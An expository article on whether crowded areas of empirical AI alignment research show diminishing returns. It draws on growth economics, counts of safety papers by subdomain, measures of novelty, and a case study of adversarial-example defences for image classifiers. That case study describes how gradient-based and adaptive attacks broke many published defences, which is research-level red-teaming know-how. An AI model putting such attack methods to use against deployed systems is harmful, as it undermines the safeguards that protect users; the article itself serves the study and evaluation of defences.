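# Diminishing Returns in Crowded Areas of Empirical AI Alignment Research

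## What diminishing returns means for a research field

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they don't. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers misuse and reliability. In empirical alignment research, teams experiment on trained models by changing their training, inputs or internal activations and measuring what happens. Conceptual alignment research uses arguments, definitions and mathematics to address questions such as what it would take for a highly capable system to accept correction from the people who run it. Many papers contain some of both.

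Some areas of empirical alignment research now produce papers in large numbers. Examples include work on jailbreaks (inputs that make a language model produce content its safeguards should block), sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set), and benchmarks for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy). One view is that each further paper in such an area adds less than the one before, and that authors duplicate one another's work. Another is that a growing area builds up tools, datasets and trained people, so that later researchers get more done. These views concern different quantities, which growth economists have a simple way to distinguish.

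### Marginal and average return

The marginal return of a field is the value that one more paper or researcher adds to it. The average return is the field's total value divided by the number of papers or researchers. Suppose ten papers, each worth 100 units of value, expose a serious flaw in how developers train their models, and ninety later papers, each worth 1 unit, describe small variations. The hundred papers are worth 1,090 units, or about 11 each. A funder who relied on the average would expect about 11 units from the next paper but would get only 1.

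By the same numbers, paper 101 is a poor use of someone's time even though the field as a whole was a very good investment. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the field wasted its money because the next paper would be dull, or to defend that paper by pointing to what the field has already achieved.

Averages also mislead people who set research priorities because research left undone today usually gets done later by somebody else. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that the average would be the right measure if that research could never happen later. A researcher who does the work now contributes the time saved, plus whatever others build on it in the meantime. In a crowded area, the next team may be only weeks behind, in which case the time saved is small even if the result is important.

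### Duplication and replication

Duplication occurs when two groups unintentionally produce the same result, so the second adds little. It builds up quickly. Suppose a field has 100 equally good ideas, and each team picks one at random without knowing what the others picked. The chance that none of n teams picks a given idea is 0.99^n, so n teams cover 100 × (1 − 0.99^n) ideas on average. The first 100 teams cover about 63 ideas, the next 100 add about 23, and the 100 after that add 8 or 9. After 100 teams have finished, the average team has contributed 0.63 of an idea, but team 101 has only a 37% chance of picking a new one. This decline is due to duplication alone, since the teams are all diligent and the ideas are equally good.

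The drop from 63 ideas to 23 has two causes. If the later teams first read everything the earlier teams had published and drew only from the remaining ideas, they would add about 34. So 29 of the 40 missing ideas are lost because the supply is running out, and 11 because teams repeat finished work. Better literature searches can recover at most those 11.

Researchers tend to pick the same ideas because they read the same papers, go to the same conferences and may put their questions to the same AI tools. If half of all picks fall on ten fashionable ideas, the first 100 teams cover only about 48 ideas instead of the 63 they would cover by picking at random. Here, a subfield counts as crowded when it has many papers or researchers relative to the number of distinct questions they study, so fashion can crowd a subfield that still has plenty of open questions.

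Economists call this kind of congestion "stepping on toes". Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, describe an accidental form, in which two researchers independently make the same improvement to inkjet printing, and a deliberate one, in which firms race to develop the same computer chip because the winner gets the patent. Few machine learning papers involve a patent, but credit for being first gives researchers a similar reason to race.

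Replication, which means deliberately repeating a study to test whether its result holds, can be worthwhile. Its value depends on how much the result was in doubt. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) cites a large psychology project that reproduced only 36 of 97 published results by the criterion of statistical significance. At those odds, a replication can easily change what other researchers should believe. An eleventh confirmation of the same result can do little to change their beliefs. A replication is also worth more if other people rely on the result, and if the second team changes enough (another model, its own code) to give the result a fair chance of failing. The team has to be willing to publish a failure. Sobkowicz notes that replications are very rare in the social sciences, where they are badly needed, and that funding agencies push for novelty instead.

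Duplication and replication are harder to distinguish than their definitions suggest. When two teams happen to run the same study, readers still get two independent measurements, which have some of the value of a planned replication. Much of that value is lost if each team presents its result as new and uses its own data and scoring method, because then nobody can tell whether the results agree.

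### A production function for knowledge

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, started from a mismatch. Growth models of the time implied that a larger research effort would make the economy grow faster, and the record of the industrialised countries did not bear that out. His repair was a modified model of how research turns into growth. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, sets out the part that matters here, which apart from the choice of letters is this:

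new knowledge = δ · L^λ · A^φ

L is the number of researchers (Jones also adjusts it for their skill), A is the stock of existing knowledge, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much more new knowledge a field produces when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so output per researcher falls by about 29%. Differentiating the equation with respect to L shows that an additional researcher always adds λ times the average output per researcher, so with λ at 0.5, a newcomer adds half the average. The 0.5 is only an illustration. Jones does not measure λ at this point either; he writes that "one imagines" it lies below 1 because of duplication.

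In the field with 100 ideas, λ falls as more teams work at once. Doubling the number of teams from 10 to 20 increases the number of ideas they cover by 90%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.93. Doubling it from 100 to 200 increases coverage by 37%, for a λ of about 0.45. So a low λ depends on the number of people relative to the number of questions, and λ can rise again if somebody opens up new questions.

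The exponent φ (phi) governs how existing knowledge affects new work, and Jones uses it to combine two opposing effects. Past discoveries make today's researchers more effective, which he calls standing on shoulders. But researchers also tend to find the obvious ideas first, which makes later ideas harder to find. The exponent is positive if the first effect is stronger and negative if the second is. When φ is positive, the field has increasing returns, in the sense that earlier work makes each later paper or researcher more productive.

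Crowding therefore affects output through λ and shared tools affect it through φ, so a field can suffer from crowding while it benefits from shared tools. If both exponents are 0.5, doubling only the number of researchers raises total output by 41% but lowers output per researcher. If the stock of usable knowledge also doubles, total output doubles and each researcher is as productive as before.

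Over a longer period φ matters even more, because today's output becomes part of tomorrow's A. Jones shows that on a steady growth path the stock of knowledge is proportional to L^(λ/(1−φ)). With λ fixed at 0.5, a permanent doubling of the number of researchers then has these effects:

| φ | New knowledge per year, right after the doubling | Stock of knowledge, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | × 1.41 | × 1.19 |
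| 0 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 2 |
| 0.75 | × 1.41 | × 4 |

The middle column is the same in every row, so two people could agree on how crowded a field is today and still expect anything from a 19% gain to a fourfold one from doubling its researchers. The break-even point is λ + φ = 1. Above it, doubling the researchers eventually more than doubles what the field knows. All of this assumes a field that has grown at a steady rate for a long time. No area of alignment research is that old, so the last column indicates the direction of the effect but is not a forecast.

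Jones's explanation for the effect of shared tools is that ideas are nonrival, so one person's use of an idea takes nothing away from another's. A factory owner who builds a second chip factory needs new machines and workers but can reuse the chip design. Likewise, a thousand groups can use an open dataset as easily as ten. Trained researchers are different because, as Jones points out, a scientist can't work on two projects at the same time. This is a problem for the usual defence of growing fields, which groups trained people with tools and datasets. Tools and data add to A, but trained people add to L, where they face the same crowding as everyone else unless they take their skills to a question that fewer people study.

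There is good evidence that research in general has become harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found across a range of industries, products and firms that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This figure can't show how much crowding reduces productivity, because both the number of researchers (L) and the stock of knowledge (A) grew over those decades. The fall in output per researcher could come from duplication, from the exhaustion of easy ideas, or from both. The figure also measures productivity against a constant rate of doubling. Each doubling adds as much chip density as all the earlier doublings put together, so a researcher whose absolute contribution stayed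 the same would count as less and less productive. When φ is between 0 and 1, growing knowledge raises a researcher's absolute contribution but lowers it as a percentage of existing knowledge.

Work by Chu and Evans from 2021 addresses the effect of crowding more directly. As Sobkowicz summarises it, progress slows in the largest fields because more papers appear each year than anyone can absorb, so researchers keep citing the established classics and new ideas sometimes get no attention. Unlike duplication, this can happen even when the papers don't overlap at all, so literature searches won't help.

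### The neglectedness heuristic

If marginal returns fall as a field fills up, a researcher could look for problems that few others study. According to the neglectedness heuristic, the fact that a problem receives little work is a reason to expect more from additional work on it. The heuristic comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* quotes a version from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker with roots in that movement: "all else being equal, we prefer causes that receive less attention from others".

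Cotton-Barratt argues that in an area with many disparate problems, total returns tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources spent, at least over a reasonable range. Each doubling then adds the same amount, so going from 10 papers to 20 adds as much as going from 300 to 600. The 11th paper adds ln(11/10), or 0.0953, while the 301st adds ln(301/300), or 0.0033, so the 11th adds about 29 times as much.

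The law has some support. Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher of science, argued in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially, which is what a logarithmic law predicts. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year shows a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt concedes that easy targets running out may not fully explain it. He calls the law a first-order approximation and expects returns to be higher than it predicts early in a field's life and lower late in it.

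How quickly returns diminish depends on the curve. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which Cotton-Barratt cites, compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. On a square-root curve, the 11th paper is worth about 5 times as much as the 301st, compared with 29 times on a logarithmic curve and about 18 times in the field with 100 ideas. The earlier paper is worth more in all three cases, but the exact ratio is not reliable. The logarithmic law also assumes that the problems are not too similar to one another, so after three hundred variations on a single method, the 301st may be worth less than the law predicts.

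A bigger restriction is that the comparison holds only between topics that are equally valuable and equally tractable, meaning that the same effort makes as much progress on either. If the crowded topic matters 29 times as much, the neglected one loses its advantage. This could easily happen, since researchers prefer topics with good prospects. Under logarithmic returns, if everyone always chose the topic with the highest marginal return, a topic with thirty times the promise would end up with thirty times the papers. The next paper would then be worth the same on every topic, and looking for neglected topics would gain nothing. The heuristic helps to the extent that people pick topics for other reasons, such as habit or ease of publication.

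The main objection, made in *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, is that diminishing returns don't guarantee a higher marginal impact in neglected areas, and may be less common than people usually assume. They might not hold in a young topic, for example. Until somebody has built a usable dataset or found a first workable method, an extra paper may achieve almost nothing, and the 11th could well be worth more than the 2nd. A lone newcomer would do little good in such a topic, even though it is neglected.

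### What to ask of each case

Nobody can determine λ or φ from a list of publications. Counting papers measures output, and Sobkowicz warns that exponential growth in output does not mean exponential growth in discovery. Discovery itself is also hard to measure. One citation-based index of how much the average paper pushes its field in a new direction fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, but several groups of researchers dispute the index's validity. That leaves the slower method of examining crowded areas one at a time and asking the same three questions about each.

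Later papers on a topic may add a new finding, a better method, a correction, or a slightly altered version of something already in print. If they add little, that does not prove the topic is finished. In *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Branahl (2024) argues from cases in fundamental physics that a research programme with no fault of its own can stall because outside circumstances prevent the experiments it needs. An area of alignment research could likewise be stalled until researchers get access to better models.

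A gain in test scores may not carry over to the purpose of the work. Papers report scores, and a score is distinct from the construct, which is the property the test should measure. An area whose goal is safety can improve its scores year after year and still make no progress toward that goal, because the systems people actually use become no safer.

The value of a piece of research depends partly on whether others use it. Earlier work can make later researchers more productive only if they use its findings, code or data, and a defence protects users only once a developer adopts it. A paper with a modest result can still be valuable if other groups use its dataset.

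## How many safety papers there are, and how new they are

Crowding depends on the number of papers and the number of distinct questions, and the papers are easier to count. The most detailed count so far, from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 2,328 (4.2%) are about AI safety. Nobody has a comparable count of the distinct questions, but researchers have several ways to measure how new a paper is, and some evidence on what happens to novelty as a field grows.

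### Safety papers at three conferences

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper's main subject from its title and abstract, as either AI safety or a neighbouring subject such as fairness, reliability or general capabilities. AI safety here means misalignment and other risks from the most capable systems. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored, on a seven-point scale, how central safety was to the paper.

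| Year | Papers on safety | Safety's share of the total | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Part of the growth comes from the conferences, which accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2023. If safety had kept its 2023 share, it would have had about 187 papers in 2025 instead of 744, so the rise in share accounts for about three quarters of that year's safety papers. Some of that rise could be relabelling. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, so the count would go up if researchers began to describe the same robustness work as safety work.

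The compilers also searched the papers' full texts for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such ties in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The dedicated organisations publish far more than they used to, but everyone else's output has grown faster. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this would still leave the 2026 share below a fifth.

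The count covers only conference papers, so it omits preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety work appears. It also doesn't measure impact. The compilers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this poorly.

### What counts as a safety paper

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, made a similar count to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and found that none of the safety abstracts named them. The count covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Two other DeepSeek models sorted the papers: the first kept any that might be about safety or ethics, and the second removed those in which that concern was only a side note. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's papers.

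The two counts show the same overall trend, although they rely on models from the same family and on similar definitions. Silva checked the classification by repeating it on samples with a model from another developer. The two models gave the same answer for 98% of papers on whether to keep them at the first stage, and for 85% on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in. Most papers passed the centrality test, so the models would often have matched on it by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

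The subdomains are less certain than the totals:

| Subdomain | What it studies | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva, ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | how models work internally | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | training models to behave as intended | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | resistance to manipulated inputs | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | attacks that expose a model's weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
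| Safeguards | filters and other protections | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | supervising systems that people can't easily check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | tests for hazardous skills | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | watching models for signs of trouble | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | risks from interacting AI systems | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | models that hide their aims | 34 | 14 |
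| Agent foundations | theory of goal-directed systems | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | rules and institutions | 26 | 21 |
| Control | limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | how AI may develop | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms | models given a flaw on purpose for study | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | biological misuse | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | the interests of AI systems themselves | 2 | 1 |

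Silva also has two categories of evaluation and auditing work, with 104 papers between them, that the other count lacks.

Adversarial robustness has more than twice as many papers in one count as in the other, and red-teaming shows the opposite pattern. Together they have 584 papers in the first count and 549 in the second. These totals are close partly by luck, since the counts cover different years and conferences, but the classifiers probably put similar papers about attacks under different headings. Neither count is a reliable guide to whether red-teaming is more crowded than adversarial robustness.

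The imbalance between the top and bottom of the table is too large for labelling errors to explain. In both counts, four subdomains contain more than 70% of the papers, while control, model organisms and scheming together contain about 2% or less. This matters for setting priorities if the rare topics are at least as important as the common ones and researchers aren't publishing on them elsewhere.

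Even the large numbers don't prove crowding. Interpretability includes work on sparse autoencoders and much else, so its 657 papers could address 600 different questions or only 60. Papers on jailbreaks could fall under red-teaming, adversarial robustness or safeguards.

Broader definitions of safety change the figures more. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about neglected AI risks, includes topics such as discrimination and hate speech in its count of safety papers at leading AI conferences. It counts over 2,000 in 2025, about 12% of all papers, compared with about 600, or 9%, in 2022. That share grew by a third in three years, while the share at the three conferences on the narrow definition grew sixfold, from 1% in 2022. The venues are not identical, but the broader definition makes safety look like a much more established field in 2022.

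The largest figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research trends. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, about 260 times the three-conference count of 114 for 2019 to 2022. Most of the gap arises because ETO searched a vast collection of articles rather than the proceedings of three conferences. ETO also defines safety broadly, with prominent clusters that include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, but this accounts for much less of the gap. Safety made up 2% of all AI research by ETO's estimate and 0.7% of the papers at the three conferences, a difference of only about three times.

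ETO also reports that the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. This is an encouraging sign about the average return on safety research, but it doesn't show how much an additional article would contribute.

Two more sources show how much definitions of safety research vary. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers for safety and ethics keywords and had a language model check the matches. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, even though they lacked the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Silva found 2,182 and attributes the difference to robustness and explainability work, which Roytburg and Miller include. One of the main themes in the literature reviewed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is safe reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error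 without doing damage as they learn, but neither list of subdomains above has an entry for it.

### Measures of novelty

The number of papers does not measure how much each one adds. In *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) surveyed 37 publications on measuring novelty and concluded that peer review is the only method generally accepted across disciplines.

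The first uses citations to judge whether a paper displaced earlier work. For a given paper, let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references. The disruption score is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

A score near 1 means that later papers cite the paper instead of its predecessors, and a negative score means that they mostly cite it together with them. The score takes years to settle, so it is of little use for papers from 2026. It also undervalues useful work that adds to a line of research without replacing it, such as a careful replication or a larger dataset. As reference lists get longer, b tends to grow, because each later paper has more chances to cite both the paper and its predecessors. This is one reason researchers dispute the long decline in the index.

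A second approach looks for new elements or new combinations of old ones. A paper might count as novel if it introduces a term that no earlier paper used, or if it cites two journals that are rarely cited together. This is quick to compute, but it can easily count a small change to a known method as novel because the change has a new name, or miss a surprising result about a familiar method because the paper uses no new terms.

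Text embeddings avoid some of this dependence on vocabulary. A language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A paper counts as distinctive if its embedding is far from those of all earlier papers. But if two teams run the same test on different models and get opposite results, their papers can still have similar embeddings, because most of the text describes the same procedure.

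Every such score also depends on the comparison set. Zhao and Zhang point out that no database covers all disciplines and periods, so a paper can only be novel relative to the literature that somebody chose to include. None of these measures can distinguish duplication from replication, which differ in what the second team knew and intended.

### What happens as fields grow

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to test whether a field's size slows its progress. They expected that overloaded readers would fall back on the classics, and that many new ideas arriving at once would compete for attention, so that none would have time to build a following.

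The citation patterns fit this account. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers is more stable from year to year in larger fields. The predicted correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. With the same increase in field size, the predicted share of papers with a disruption score above zero falls from 49% to 13%.

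Their figures for highly disruptive papers, those in the top 5% by disruption score, allow a rough calculation of marginal returns. The last column multiplies the share by the size of the field:

| Papers per year in the field | Share that is highly disruptive | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field of 100,000 papers produces only 240 more disruptive papers than a field of 10,000. That is about one for every 375 extra papers, compared with one for every 11 among the first 1,000. If disruption were a good measure of value, this would be a clear case of diminishing returns. However, the figures come from comparing fields of different sizes in different years, not from an experiment that enlarged a field.

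Chu and Evans accept that they can't exclude causes other than a field's size, mainly its age. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* describes how a young field might try several directions, settle on a productive set of classic papers, and then grow because those papers are so useful. Concentrated citations would then be a sign of success. The effect of size remained significant after Chu and Evans took time into account, which is evidence that age isn't the whole explanation.

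How this applies to safety depends on whether we treat it as its own field or as part of AI. Safety had 999 papers at two conferences in 2026, which on its own puts it near the small end of the scale, where nearly half of all papers still have a positive disruption score. As part of AI, it belongs to one of the ten largest subjects in the data. Chu and Evans studied whole fields and large subfields, and say that studying smaller areas would require better ways of classifying papers, so we can't tell from their results whether a few hundred papers on one type of attack are already too many.

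*The Gerontocratization of Science*, a second study of attention by Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), examined citations in a range of disciplines. Citation inequality rose in all of them, and the lists of the 50 most-cited papers became more alike from year to year. The "elite", the group of papers that together receive 80% of a year's citations, became relatively smaller, and its average age rose by almost five years.

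To test whether growth alone could cause this, Houssard and colleagues built a simulation in which authors discover some papers at random and otherwise favour those that already have many citations. When the simulated literature grew exponentially, the old papers became more dominant, even though the model included no recommendation algorithms or pressure to publish. This shows that growth is enough to produce the effect, but not that it was the actual cause. Houssard and colleagues also found that the share of papers with no citations in their first two years has been falling, so new work does get noticed, even if it rarely displaces the old papers.

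### Repetition and exhaustion in recent work

Citations show what researchers pay attention to, but only indirectly what their papers contain. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compares the texts directly. For each year from 2015 to 2025, it compares 300 papers in each of eight subjects, including machine learning, with 3,000 papers from the previous five years. The comparison set is the same size every year, so similarity can't rise merely because the literature has grown.

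The researchers cut each paper into passages of about 160 words and computed an embedding for each passage. Two passages matched if their embeddings were very close and they shared at least six specific terms, but no author and no run of five identical words. On average, the share of a paper's text in matched passages roughly tripled, from 0.432% in 2015–2020 to 1.343% in 2025. By 2025, a quarter of papers contained at least one match. In machine learning the increase was 2.8-fold, or 3.4-fold without a filter that removes generic phrases. In a second database, the increase was about 1.9-fold.

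Similar wording can come from shared jargon or from AI writing tools, which Doron-Arad and Mossel consider a plausible contributor. But the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so such tools can hardly explain its start. To compare ideas more directly, they had one language model summarise each matched passage in at most 20 words and another judge whether the two summaries made essentially the same claim. The summaries matched in 139 pairs in 2025, compared with about 26 a year in 2015–2020. The 2025 sample had 2,400 papers, so at most about 6% of them contained such a passage. The true figure could be higher, because the sample was compared with only 3,000 earlier papers, a small part of any large literature. A paper that repeats a claim in one passage may still be original, since even very original papers restate known facts.

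The citation check suggests duplication more strongly. Only 5.3% of the matched pairs had a detectable citation from the later paper to the earlier one. Authors could have left out a paper they knew, or both papers could have drawn on a third, but this is what we would expect if researchers often repeat points without knowing someone already made them.

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) instead studied the supply of ideas, using 7.18 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unequally attention was spread across keywords with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all keywords get equal attention and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient was roughly flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer,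 the design behind today's language models, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years.

Lu and colleagues then treated every noun as an idea. A noun entered the stock of active ideas once it had appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years, and left it after three years below that level. The share of new ideas jumped and then declined after both AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and the Transformer. The stock grew towards a ceiling and later dropped below it, more steeply after the Transformer than after AlexNet. They conclude that a breakthrough draws in so many researchers that it uses up the variety of ideas from which the next breakthrough would have come.

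Nouns are limited evidence for that conclusion. "Alignment" was an ordinary word in computer science long before people applied it to the goals of AI systems, so its new meaning would not count as a new idea. The most recent decline is also the least certain. Lu and colleagues say the period after 2022 is too short to support a definite claim, and they collected their data in December 2025, when databases may still have been missing papers from that year. Their results also contain some evidence of increasing returns, because each breakthrough raised the ceiling, and AI kept producing more new ideas than the rest of computer science as it became more crowded.

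### Evidence on safety subfields

No published study appears to measure duplication or novelty within a safety subfield. The closest is Doron-Arad and Mossel's side analysis of preprints cross-listed under language, machine learning and AI, a combination that fits much of the safety research on language models. The share of text in these preprints that matched earlier ones rose from about 0.12% in 2015–2020 to about 0.34% in 2025. Some of this increase would have occurred even if researchers had kept writing as before, because the analysis compared each paper with all the earlier preprints available, a pool that grew every year.

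The general studies give reason to expect more repetition in safety research than there was five years ago, since safety papers come from the same research culture as the rest of machine learning. They don't show which subfields are worst affected. They also miss duplication between papers published close together, which should be the most common kind in a fast-moving area. Doron-Arad and Mossel compared each paper only with papers from earlier calendar years, so they would have missed two teams publishing the same jailbreak in March and April of the same year.

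Duplication could also occur between safety and ethics researchers, who rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations in their data stayed within one field or the other. Researchers in both fields study why models are hard to understand, under the names of interpretability and transparency. Their lack of contact makes unintended overlap more likely, but Roytburg and Miller did not check whether the papers overlap.

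Somebody could test this directly, because the list of 2,328 papers in the three-conference count has been published. They would extract each paper's main claim, look for earlier or simultaneous papers with the same claim, and check whether its authors knew of them. Until then, the best substitute is to read the papers on one topic closely, as in a review of 70 sycophancy papers.

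## Adversarial examples for image classifiers, 2014 to 2020

Research on adversarial examples for image classifiers is the best precedent for today's crowded areas. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers settled early on one standard problem with one score, and thousands of papers followed, so it is easier to see how much additional papers contributed here than in newer areas.

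### The standard problem

Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial examples in 2013 with *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. They very slightly altered the pixels of images that a leading classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier then labelled them differently, although to a person they typically looked the same as the originals. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has refuted many defences against such changes, gives an example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier recognises a photo of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but labels the altered copy guacamole with 99% confidence.

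In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples measurable by asking how often a classifier makes mistakes when an attacker may change each image by no more than a fixed amount. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues later wrote, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), that the three had meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and had hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.

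The most common version uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker knows everything about the model and may change every colour value in the image, but each by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. If x is an image, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the change, then

robust accuracy = share of test images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

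Computing a classifier's robust accuracy exactly would mean proving, for each image it gets right, that no permitted change causes an error, which is intractable for a large network. Researchers instead run the best attacks they have and report how many images the model still gets right, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives three reasons to study adversarial examples. First, some systems face real attackers. Second, searching for failures deliberately can reveal rare ones that random tests would probably miss. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. Third, the performance gap between people and classifiers is far larger on adversarially altered images than on ordinary ones, which suggests that classifiers recognise objects differently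 from people.

### Defences published and refuted

A defence is a change to a model, its training or its inputs that is meant to make the model more robust. Researchers proposed many defences, and most failed the first serious test by someone else. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) counted 13 defence papers at a single conference, ICLR 2018. They tested the nine that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof.

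Six of the nine defences failed completely, with accuracy under attack between 0% and 9%. A seventh, tested on easier images of handwritten digits, fell to 55%. The usual attacks search for a harmful change to an image by following the model's gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. All seven defences made the gradient useless for this search, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. Adversarial examples still existed, but the defences' developers mistook the failed search for robustness.

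Some teams that proposed defenses had considered stronger tests and dismissed them. One team reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tried and called a more thorough attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

Only two of the nine accepted papers proposed defences that withstood attack, and only one of those, the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues, advanced the state of the art in robustness. It kept 47% accuracy against changes of the usual size and over 70% against changes half that size. The other defence had been tested properly in its own paper, but its reported accuracy against the half-size changes was just 16%.

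The conference also had some overlap of the kind that crowding produces, with four of the nine papers forming two pairs of similar defences. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, both of which failed, used nearly the same idea. Each cleaned up the input with a generative image model before classifying it, but they used different types of model. In the other pair, the weaker of the two defences that survived was closely related to Madry and colleagues' method.

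The natural remedy was better testing. Carlini (2018) published advice in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, which he later expanded with a larger group into *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The main recommendation is to test each defence with an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for that defence with full knowledge of how it works, rather than relying only on standard attacks that worked on earlier defences.

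Researchers took up the advice, but their results did not become much more reliable. Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 more defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke all of them. Almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but it was often one that somebody else had designed for a different defence, which defeats its purpose. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says the work on the 13 defences took four researchers two months.

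Tramer and colleagues picked papers to illustrate a variety of strategies, so the fact that all 13 defences failed does not show that defences had got worse since 2018. Only four of the nine defences from 2018 came with complete source code, but the code for all 13 later ones was released or supplied on request. The failures were also more varied than in 2018, and no single attack strategy would have worked on all 13.

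Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that earlier refutations, including the one by Athalye and colleagues, had shown to be less robust than claimed. With the 13 from 2020, that makes 31 defences that just four papers showed to be overstated. In his talk, Carlini demonstrates an attack on another defence, from a leading security conference. The attack used in the defence's original evaluation had raised the model's accuracy on a subset of images from 92% to 100%. This should have been a warning, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged and so should never make a model more accurate. Carlini changed one character in the test code and the accuracy fell to 5%.

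### The slowdown after 2020

Carlini kept his own count of the literature. Carlini (2018), a reading list last updated in November 2019, linked to over 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. In the talk, given about ten years after the first papers, he puts the total at over nine thousand. His list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation. The count covers all papers on adversarial examples, many of which had nothing to do with CIFAR-10.

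The talk's main evidence is a graph of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2020 the trend looked roughly linear, and extending the line would have given about 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, Carlini says, "We plateaued." He was warning alignment researchers not to repeat this history with language models.

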